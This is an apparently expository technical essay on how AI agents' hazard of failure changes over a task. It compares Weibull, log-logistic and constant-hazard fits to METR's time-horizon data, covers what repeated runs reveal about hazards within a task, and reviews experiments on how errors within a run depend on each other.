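In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, an alternative Ord had named, and the fitted hazard fell with task length for every AI model. Ord now expects agents to do better than a constant hazard implies on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The tasks that agents can complete 99% of the time would therefore be shorter than a constant hazard implies. How much shorter depends on the curve, and the data barely distinguish between the candidates.

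### The Weibull curve

The Weibull curve adds one number, the shape κ, to the half-life formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

The hazard at task length t is then

h(t) = (κ × ln(2) / T50) × (t/T50)^(κ−1)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as t grows if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. When κ is 0.6, each doubling of t cuts the hazard by 24%. T50 sets the scale, and raising it lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every length. Hamilton's version is the same curve, but sets the scale by the length at which success has fallen to 37%.

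Hamilton published the refit in January 2026 and reran it on 3 February, after METR released new data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value. Hamilton warned against reading much into this, since early models failed so often that their shape parameters are hard to estimate.

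Ord was persuaded by the Weibull curve's shape parameter, which was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because that curve includes the constant hazard as a special case and can hardly fit worse. The models were tested on the same tasks, so, as with the 80% horizons above, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person's lower shape would mean more successes on very long tasks and fewer on very short ones. The human curve, with a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours and a shape of 0.37, implies a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds, which is absurd. The fit may describe how human success declines over hours, but its predictions about what people can do almost without fail are not believable.

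### The hazard in METR's own curve

METR's log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), has a hazard too, although METR does not use it that way:

h(t) = β × (1 − S(t)) / t

On tasks much longer than T50, S(t) is close to zero and the hazard is roughly β/t, so doubling the task length roughly halves the hazard. The hazard also falls on short tasks if β is 1 or less, but if β is above 1 it rises at first and then falls.

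Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives a quick test for which case applies, since β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. All six recent agents compared with the half-life model above meet this condition, with ratios of 0.10 to 0.23. METR's fits therefore imply, as Hamilton's do, that the hazard falls with task length, but the hazard can fall across a collection of tasks without falling within any single task.

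The result is less uniform on METR's original collection of 170 tasks, where Zhao estimated β above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). On the enlarged collection, β was above 1 for only one of 20 models. Both the models and the tasks differ between the two collections, so the fitted shape may depend on the tasks as well as the agents.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves and found that each fitted better for seven models, while an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured log-logistic. Hamilton still found Weibull more natural, because the log-logistic failure rate falls too quickly as tasks get easier, whereas real systems still make occasional random errors. Ord also leans towards Weibull, arguing that it was the more plausible curve before anyone looked at the data.

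### Three 99% horizons for the same agent

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. Solving each formula for the task length at which success equals p gives

Weibull: T_p = T50 × (log₂(1/p))^(1/κ)

Log-logistic: T_p = T50 × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

A shape of 0.6 is typical of Hamilton's fits. A β of 0.8 is reasonable because the average METR used in its comparison of domains is about 0.87 in these units.

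| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 hours | 41 hours | 57 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 1 minute 55 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 6 seconds |

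The Weibull and log-logistic columns are close between 80% and 20%. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, one for where it crosses 50% and one for how steeply it falls there, and matching both keeps the curves close around that point. On a logarithmic time axis, their slopes there are equal when β is about 1.39 times κ, so a shape of 0.6 corresponds to a β of 0.83. Their predicted success rates are within five percentage points of each other for every task length from 1.5 to 40 hours. The constant-hazard curve has only one adjustable number, so it already differs from the other two at 80%.

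For very short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to t^κ under Weibull and to t^β under log-logistic. Cutting the chance of failure to a tenth therefore requires tasks 46 times shorter under Weibull, 18 times shorter under log-logistic and ten times shorter under a constant hazard, and the gap between the models widens with each further tenfold cut.

Ord gives the Weibull 99% horizon as a twentieth of the log-logistic one, compared with about a quarter in the table. The ratio depends heavily on the fitted numbers. Changing β from 0.8 to 1.1, with everything else unchanged, would produce roughly Ord's figure.

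Testing agents on easy tasks could help distinguish the curves, but it would take many tasks. On one-minute tasks, this agent would fail 1.5% of the time under Weibull and 0.6% under log-logistic. An 80% chance of telling those rates apart at the usual 5% significance level would require about 800 different one-minute tasks, each attempted once. METR's whole collection has 228 tasks of all lengths. Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs of one task tend to end the same way. Hamilton estimated that failure rates around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

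Telling the curves apart is no easier on long tasks. At 40 hours the predicted success rates are 20% and 25%, and distinguishing them would take more than 600 tasks of that length. METR's collection has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

### Barry's comparison of curves

The statistician Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's standard fit in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a 2026 research note for METR. They included Weibull curves, curves with fatter tails, and methods that assume no particular formula.

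Barry started from the observation that agents occasionally fail tasks they should find trivial. If the log-logistic curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the agent manages 90%, the fitting procedure penalises the curve severely. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To demonstrate this, Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

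One of the alternatives caps success at 99.5%, however easy the task. Barry chose this figure with research on human reliability in mind, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100. For the ten-hour agent in the table, the cap would shorten the log-logistic 50% horizon by about 1% but reduce the 99% horizon from 1 minute 55 seconds to 48 seconds. The agent would have no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate could never exceed 99.5%.

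Across reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Estimates for other models generally varied less. Barry then left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used curves fitted to the rest to predict the agent's results on it. Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic curve did about equally well. The best predictions came from a log-logistic curve with the same β for every agent.

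Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. Before seeing the fit, Ord was quite sure that the shape of its curve would be closer to the human one. The fitted curve instead had a shape like that of other agents, with a scale like that of humans. He suspected noise. If agents' slopes differ so little that one shared slope predicts better than separate ones, noise is a good explanation for much of the difference between any two agents.

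Part of the discrepancy may also have come from METR's fitting mistake, which METR had not yet corrected when Ord wrote. The procedure penalised steep slopes, and METR found that this had lowered 80% horizons generally and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The corrected figures leave little of the discrepancy to explain. They give Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, which correspond to a Weibull shape of about 0.64. A human shape of 0.37 would have required an 80% horizon of only 14 minutes.

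The choice of slope matters more for Opus 4.6. Its published horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.6, and extending that curve gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. Starting from the same runs, Barry's shared-slope fit implies a β of about 0.84 and a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while the half-life model gave ten minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed the advantage of a shared slope, which beat METR's original fit on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They did better still with a spline, a flexible curve that takes its shape from the data, again shared by all agents. Most of the gain was for agents with horizons of two to 15 minutes, because the spline can follow the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, while the Weibull and log-logistic curves can't. The fitted hazard is close to zero in that stretch and the curve declines more steeply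 on either side, but a single shape parameter averages over these differences.

### Noise in the task lengths

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also distort the curves. Barry's note for METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some long tasks are therefore recorded as short, and some short tasks as long, which makes success seem to decline more gradually with task length than it does.

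Barry tried to correct for noise in the times by adding more of it, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's Weibull 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. Those figures imply that the Weibull shape parameter rises from about 0.5 to 0.66, which would lengthen the 99% horizon from about 8 seconds to about 40. Measurement noise may therefore account for some of the apparent fall in the hazard, but on this estimate not all of it.

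After the adjustment, the log-logistic curves gave 50% horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes with a separate slope and 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared one, much closer to the Weibull figure than before. Barry put little weight on the exact values and could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons, and found that this widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

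### Disagreement at 80%

Even 80% may be too high a success rate to extrapolate to safely. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In this model, an 80% horizon can mean either the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has that chance on a task picked at random. The two definitions give the same length at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80%, Moss calculated 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second. METR's original figure was 15 minutes.

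Moss first thought METR's horizons used the average-task definition, which would make them far too optimistic for anyone giving an agent an arbitrary task. Thomas Kwa of METR and Barry both replied that METR's fit already pools hard and easy tasks of each length, so it is closer to the random-task definition. Moss accepted the correction, but they did not settle the size of the effect. Barry had built a similar model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suggested that Moss's model treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If so, much of the tenfold gap would come from those errors.

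### Forecasts of high reliability

The choice of curve also changes the predicted wait between 50% and 99% success on tasks of a given length. The horizon must double 6.1 times under the half-life model, 8.3 times under the log-logistic curve in the table, and 10.2 times under the Weibull curve. At 129 days per doubling, the waits are 2.2, 2.9 and 3.6 years. Like the earlier estimates, these assume that the curve keeps its shape, as Hamilton's fits suggest it has so far.

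Pranay Mahendrakar drew the same contrast in *Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint. Its full title states that the 50% trend barely depends on which account of failure is right, while every high-reliability forecast depends on it. Ord had already called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and the calculations above are consistent with that. Estimates of a 99% horizon rely on an assumption about the curve and a few failures at very easy tasks, whereas those of a 50% horizon use tasks where agents both succeed and fail often.

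According to Zhao, Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar recommends running agents on each task repeatedly and publishing the distribution of success rates across tasks. This would show whether an agent that averages 80% at some length succeeds about 80% of the time on each task, or always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest.

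## Separating differences between tasks from changes within a task

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy. Its half-life is 10 minutes on the hard ones and 1,000 minutes on the easy ones, and its hazard is constant within every task. Its overall success rate on tasks of t minutes is the average of two half-life curves:

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/10) + ½ × 2^(−t/1000)

This gives about 75% at 10 minutes, 47% at 100 minutes and 25% at 1,000 minutes. A single constant hazard that gave 75% at 10 minutes would give 5% at 100 minutes and almost nothing at 1,000, so anyone who saw only these three numbers would conclude that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

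The hazard of the whole collection falls from 3.5% per minute at the start to less than 0.1% at 100 minutes, but only because the mix of surviving tasks changes. By 100 minutes the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all the tasks it is still succeeding at are easy. Demographers call this kind of hidden factor frailty. Frail people tend to die young, so the death rate among survivors can level off even while each survivor's own risk keeps rising.

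Ord warned of this effect in 2025, and the falling hazard that later changed his mind could be an example of it. METR's tasks do differ in difficulty at a given length. Barry's note for METR lists Claude Opus 4.5's success rates on the five eight-hour RE-Bench problems as 100%, 50%, 25%, 25% and 0%.

The distinction matters when deciding whether to split a task. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, and the task can be divided into two equal parts, each given to a fresh copy of the agent, with nothing lost in the handover. With a constant hazard, splitting makes no difference. If the hazard rises within the task with a Weibull shape of 2, splitting raises success to 71%, because neither copy runs long enough to reach the higher hazard of the original second half. If the hazard falls with a shape of 0.6, splitting lowers success to 40%, because both copies go through the risky opening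 stretch.

The distinction also matters for high reliability. In the mixture, the 99% horizon is 17 seconds for a task picked at random. A user who could recognise the easy tasks would have a 99% horizon of 14.5 minutes on those.

### What a fitted curve allows

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao worked out which hazards within a task are compatible with a given curve across tasks. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

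p = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Z is the task's frailty, which is larger for harder tasks, and s sets the time scale. The within-task shape k works like the Weibull shape in the previous section but describes a single task, so a k above 1 means the hazard rises as the task goes on.

Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k that is at least β, but from no smaller k. A Weibull curve with shape κ can likewise come from any k that is at least κ. The fitted shape is a minimum for k because averaging over tasks of different difficulty always makes the curve flatter. For example, a curve with a β of 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2) within each task.

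Nobody can rule out a rising hazard from such a curve, as an extreme case shows. Suppose an agent works flawlessly on each task up to some point and then always fails, so that its hazard jumps from zero to certain failure. If that point comes before 10 minutes on 25% of tasks, between 10 and 100 minutes on 28%, between 100 and 1,000 minutes on 22%, and after 1,000 minutes on the remaining 25%, the agent has the same three success rates as in the mixture. A suitable choice of failure points can reproduce any declining curve.

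If β is above 1, the hazard across tasks rises at first, which no mixture of constant or falling hazards within individual tasks can produce. Under Zhao's model, the fits with β above 1 on METR's original collection, including those for o3 and GPT-5, therefore imply that the hazard rises within tasks.

Differences between tasks can also be large enough to produce the Weibull shapes that Hamilton found. Zhao simulated an agent whose hazard was constant within each task, on tasks that varied widely in difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models.

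### Running the same task twice

Running an agent more than once on the same task provides the missing information. Pass^2 is the probability, averaged over tasks, that two separate runs of the same task both succeed. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, a task with success probability p contributes p² to this average.

Three agents with the same 47% success rate in single runs of 100-minute tasks can have different values of pass^2. In the mixture, the agent completes 93.3% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so pass^2 is half of 0.933², or about 43.5%. The agent that always fails at a fixed point gets the same result in both runs, so its pass^2 equals its single-run success rate of 47%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the hazard fell within each of them, pass^2 would be 0.467², or 22%.

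Comparing pass^2 at 100 minutes with S at 200 minutes shows whether the hazard changes within a task. Two runs of a 100-minute task take the agent through the first 100 minutes twice, while one run of a 200-minute task takes it through the first 100 minutes once and then through a second 100. If the hazard is constant, the total risk is the same, so pass^2 at 100 minutes should equal S(200), as it does in the mixture, where both are 43.5%. If the hazard falls within a task, the second 100 minutes are safer than the first, so the long run succeeds more often than both short runs do, and if the hazard rises, it succeeds less often.

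Zhao's formula makes this exact. For a task with frailty Z, the chance that both runs succeed is

p² = e^(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = e^(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance of a single success on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

The pass^2 curve shows the chance that two runs of a task both succeed. When task length is plotted in doublings, this curve is the single-run curve shifted 1/k doublings toward shorter tasks, where k is the Weibull shape parameter. A shift of one doubling means the hazard is constant during a task, a smaller shift means it rises, and a larger shift means it falls. For r runs, the shift is log₂(r)/k doublings.

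The table applies this to a log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8, at the length where a single run succeeds half the time.

| Within-task shape (k) | Hazard within a task | Shift (1/k) | pass^2 at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 1.25 doublings | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 1 doubling | 36% |
| 2 | Rising | 0.5 doublings | 43% |

Zhao proves that the shift is at least one doubling at every length if the average hazard from the start of a task to time t never rises as t grows. The direction of the shift therefore does not depend on the Weibull formula. But a constant hazard and a slightly falling one give similar values of pass^2, so telling them apart takes a lot of data.

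### How often repeated runs agree

METR's data can be used for this test because its agents attempt each task several times. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of an agent's runs of a task had the same outcome. If success depended only on task length and the runs were otherwise independent, this should have happened for about 60% of the sets of runs, but it happened for 83%. Even the expected figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given agent. On a task with a true success rate of 50%, eight independent runs would all have the same outcome less than 1% of the time.

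An agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, so the more detailed model allows for its runs of that task to be more alike than the task's difficulty alone would explain. Additional runs of the same task then add less information, so the model gives them less weight.

Moss had estimated the spread in difficulty in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. In Moss's model, a sizeable share of tasks were as hard as average tasks 22 times as long, which is why the 80% horizons for an average task and for a random task were so far apart. If horizons keep growing exponentially, the model predicts 80% success on an average month-long task in February 2029 and on a random one in October 2030. The true gap is probably smaller, because of the errors in human times that Barry pointed out.

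High agreement between runs shows that tasks differ, but learning about the hazard requires measuring the shift. *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, did something close to this, according to Zhao. Merlet Echavarría fitted curves for pass^4, the chance that four runs of a task all succeed, and compared their 50% horizons with those for single runs. The pass^4 horizons were on average 2.33 times shorter on METR's original task collection and 2.39 times shorter on the enlarged one. At these ratios, an agent with a 12-hour single-run horizon would have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of about five hours.

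If the hazard were constant within every task, the pass^4 horizon would be a quarter of the ordinary one. If every task either always succeeded or always failed, the two horizons would be equal. In Zhao's model, the ratio of the ordinary horizon to the pass^4 horizon is 4^(1/k), so the measured averages imply a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises within a task. Merlet Echavarría interpreted the ratio only as a gap in reliability and did not model what happens within a task.

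### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao estimated the shift for each model from METR's two public releases of individual runs. TH1.0 has 41,629 runs on the original task collection, and TH1.1 has 24,008 runs on the enlarged one. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so agreement between them is not an independent replication. After excluding models with too few repeated tasks, Zhao had 33 models in TH1.0 and 20 in TH1.1.

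For each model, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to the single-run results, then shifted it horizontally until it matched the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of six runs on a task, both runs succeed in 12 of the 30 ordered pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 40%. Squaring the success rate would give 44%, which is too high on average because it also counts each run as paired with itself. Zhao obtained 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling families of similar tasks.

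In the main analyses, no model's interval for 1/k was entirely above 1. Repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, although many intervals are too wide to rule this out.

Zhao found signs of a rising hazard for the strongest models, those whose 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fit (five models in TH1.0 and ten in TH1.1). The table shows how many had an interval entirely below 1, out of those for which Zhao could calculate one.

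| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

The second row excludes pairs of runs launched together, which may share a faulty server or some other cause of failure and so agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Such agreement makes 1/k too small and the hazard seem to rise. Zhao grouped runs into batches by start time, with at least an hour between batches, and used only pairs from different batches. All five models in TH1.0 still had intervals below 1. In TH1.1 the test was possible for only five models. The intervals for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex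 were below 1, while those for Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6 extended slightly above 1.

Some estimates are far from what a constant hazard would give. GPT-5's 1/k in TH1.0 was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54, for pairs from different batches. Taken literally, this means that doubling a task's length would multiply its cumulative hazard by almost ten. A task that GPT-5 completed 99% of the time at one hour would succeed 91% of the time at two hours and 38% at four. With a constant hazard, it would succeed 96% of the time at four hours. Such a steep drop looks more like the agent reaching the limit of what it can do than like a gradual build-up of mistakes.

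The result for TH1.1 disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. This may be partly because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates of 1/k also change. Across all eligible models in TH1.1, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times, though only 13 of the 20 models had enough tasks for the last figure. Oddly, the combined figure is lower than both of the others. This may be because METR estimated times mainly for long tasks, so the kind of task changes along the curve. Zhao suggests this and timing errors as possible explanations but could not establish either.

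### Conditions for reading the shift as a change in hazard

Using pairs from different batches does not make the runs fully independent, because a fault that persists across batches would still make them agree. Zhao also compared agreement within batches with agreement between them and found no overall excess, but the check had little power. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the excess at most 13% of the time. The leftover correlation would have to be at least 0.26 in TH1.1 and 0.57 in TH1.0 to reduce the result for one of the strongest models to a constant hazard.

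The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. This is doubtful for METR's tasks, because the shortest are single actions and the longest are research problems. Nguyen and Fithian's model lets the spread vary with length. In two of Zhao's artificial examples where the kind of task changed with length, a true 1/k of 0.5 came out as 0.32 and 0.70, so the distortion can go in either direction.

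Choosing tasks by their results also biases the estimates. In one of Zhao's examples, dropping tasks that every model or no model solved, because they seem uninformative, gave an estimated 1/k of 1.69 when the true value was 1. That would make a constant hazard look like a falling one. A similar bias may arise if METR reran difficult long tasks more often than others.

Even if all these conditions hold, calling k a change within a task requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't test this, because each task appears at only one length. A two-hour task may instead require an idea that the agent lacks from the start. In that case, a k above 1 means that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs, and doesn't show whether an agent becomes more error-prone as it works.

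### Errors in the human times

Random errors in human times probably do not explain the signs of a rising hazard. Some tasks are recorded as two hours long only because the people METR timed were slow, so the true lengths of tasks recorded at one hour and two hours differ by less than a factor of two on average. A doubling of true length therefore corresponds to more than a doubling of recorded time, which makes 1/k too large and a rising hazard harder to detect.

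Zhao applied Barry's correction for noise in the human times. For the strongest models, this lowered the median 1/k from 0.52 to 0.43 in TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 in TH1.0, further from a constant hazard. The correction is too large, though, if the true lengths scatter around the recorded length, as happens when a researcher records tasks of various lengths as "four hours". Such errors don't change the shift, but the correction would still lower 1/k.

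Systematic errors are more worrying. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked for the data to check. If METR did, the recorded times for the hardest tasks are too short. Difficulty would then grow faster than recorded time, and the estimated k could be above 1 even if the hazard were constant.

The longest tasks may have the opposite problem. Barry argues in a note for METR that most of these tasks' recorded lengths are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. As a rough check, Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. The cap does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a six-hour estimate for a task that really takes two.

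### The same task at several lengths

To settle the question, one would run an agent repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes nested versions, in which each shorter task is the opening part of a longer one. For example, one could stop a four-hour software project at the points a human would reach after one and two hours, and score the agent's work at each.

The researcher would then compare pass^2 on the one-hour versions with single-run success on the two-hour versions of the same tasks. With a constant hazard, the two rates are equal, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent completes every one-hour version 90% of the time, its predicted success rate at two hours is 81% with a constant hazard and 73% with a within-task shape of 1.6, the value Merlet Echavarría's ratios imply. Several hundred runs at each length would be enough to distinguish these, and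 METR has already released far more runs than that.

The parts would need to be interchangeable, so that researchers could vary their order. Otherwise the hazard would seem to rise for any agent on a project whose hardest part comes last. Zhao also suggests planting errors in some runs to see whether an agent recovers from them or makes more mistakes afterwards. Sinha and colleagues already control the length of their addition task in this way.

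## Whether errors within a run are independent

METR's data record how each run ended, but not which steps went wrong. Testing whether one error affects another requires a task in which a program can check every step, so most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks.

Errors within a run can be dependent in two ways. One error can make later errors more likely, for example because the agent reads its own wrong answer and relies on it. Errors can also share a cause. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may get many later steps wrong without any of these errors causing another.

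### What dependence does to the power model

Suppose an agent gets a step wrong 1% of the time until its first error, and 20% of the time after that. If a task has 100 steps and any error makes it fail, the agent succeeds 0.99^100, or 37%, of the time. The higher error rate after the first error doesn't change this figure, because the run has already failed by then. But it lowers the average accuracy over all steps to 92%, and a researcher who used that average, assuming independent errors, would predict success in only about one run in 4,000.

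Now suppose the errors within a run share a cause. The agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half its runs and 98.1% in the other half, so the average is 99%. The power model again predicts 37% success over 100 steps, but the agent succeeds 53% of the time. Over 400 steps, the model predicts 1.8% success, but the agent succeeds 34% of the time, almost always in the more accurate runs.

Both kinds of dependence therefore make p^n too pessimistic when p is the average accuracy, and neither can make success fall faster than exponentially with length. Under the power model, 53% success at 100 steps implies 28% at 200, while the agent with good and bad runs manages 42%. If an agent managed only 15%, either the extra steps were harder or the agent became more error-prone even in runs without earlier errors. These conclusions can fail on tasks where agents can repair their errors, because contagion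 can then turn an otherwise harmless error into a failure.

### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed their addition task so that a model needs no knowledge or plan of its own. The prompt gives each word a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total, and reports the result. The first experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All of them answered without writing out any reasoning.

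All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not reach that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though a turn could count as correct when the total was already wrong.

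A model might get worse over a run because a longer context is harder to handle, or because its own earlier errors lead it to make more, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy with an error-free history must come from the history's length, and any further loss as the share of errors rises must come from the errors. A shared cause of earlier and later errors can't explain that further loss, because the researchers decided which histories contained errors.

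Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, and that it fell further as they planted more errors. Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But planted errors still made the larger models less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce a likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

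*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy dropped by 10 to 42% when the context contained one wrong answer presented as the model's own, and by 24 to 62% when it contained five. These answers were picked at random from the available options, so the model would not necessarily have made the same mistakes. When a model then answered wrongly, it often repeated a wrong answer from its context.

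Asking models to recheck the total at every turn did not reliably help in the addition task. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked much better, and the fewer turns it was shown, the longer it stayed accurate. This remedy suits the running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is true of few real tasks.

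### Errors carried forward

A wrong number can also persist without the model making any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 ledger records, one at a time, with its reasoning mode off. For each record, the model wrote a running count of the records, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to mark the record as a duplicate instead of giving the sum. The model's answers stayed in its context.

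The model never miscounted in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of its answers, at about step 100, so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Under the scoring rule that Sinha and colleagues use, the later counts are all correct, because each is one more than the last. A researcher who compared each count with the true number would find an error at every later step, and might conclude that an error makes later errors far more likely.

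The count, which had been perfect, went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, although the rate of errors in the codes and sums showed no clear change. A single accuracy figure for the whole step would have hidden this difference. In a later experiment with runs of 200 steps, the irrelevant text led to counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. When Serval also stated the correct count before each record, no run had counting errors. Adding neutral text of the same length instead did not help.

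The model failed to handle duplicates correctly more often as the run went on, in 0.19% of steps in the first half and 1.1% in the second (counting only up to the first such failure). Most of the dependence on earlier errors can be ruled out as an explanation, because the rate still rose when Serval looked only at steps before the first error of any kind. It went from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though these are few errors. Part of the reason for the rise is that late steps were harder. Some duplicates repeated a code from 150 or 300 records earlier, which can't happen near the start, and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. It did not get worse at spotting codes from five or 40 records earlier.

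The errors in Serval's runs with the larger Qwen3-32B look more as if they shared a cause. Five of the 20 runs contained an error within the first 25 steps, and six contained none in all 400. With a constant hazard that left six runs free of errors, only one or two of the 20 would be expected to have an error that early. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the runs differed only in their records, and some sets of records may have been harder. The pattern needs replication, since there were only 20 runs.

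### Two tests of geometric decay

Under the power model, each additional step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, a pattern called geometric decay. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this with nine models and 10,664 runs. Three of the four kinds of task involved a sequence of operations, such as updating account balances or editing a piece of text. In the fourth, the agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain from link to link. Longer versions of the same tasks had more steps, up to 32 for the sequences and 16 for the chain.

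Mittal compared geometric decay with a straight line and a sudden threshold for each of 36 combinations of model and task. Geometric decay fitted best in 28, which gives the power model some support. But the alternatives were crude and did not include a curve with a slowly rising or falling hazard, such as the Weibull. On the hidden chain, some models failed much more abruptly than the power model predicts. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains, from which the power model predicts 76% for 16-step chains, but it completed only 13% of those.

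Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and calls this a rising hazard. But the average includes all the steps after a run's first failure, which a hazard excludes. Contagious errors, or errors carried forward, would also lower the average without changing the chance of a perfect run. The two findings are therefore compatible, as they are for the agent whose error rate jumps from 1% to 20%.

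Mittal's projections for longer tasks are not usable as estimates of what agents can do. They start from an average step accuracy of 61%, which under geometric decay gives 1.9% success over eight steps and practically none over 100. The paper instead gives 42% and 24%, without explaining how it calculated them. Averaging many separate curves could produce such a slow decline if some of them were almost flat, but then little could be inferred about any particular model or task from a single accuracy of 61%.

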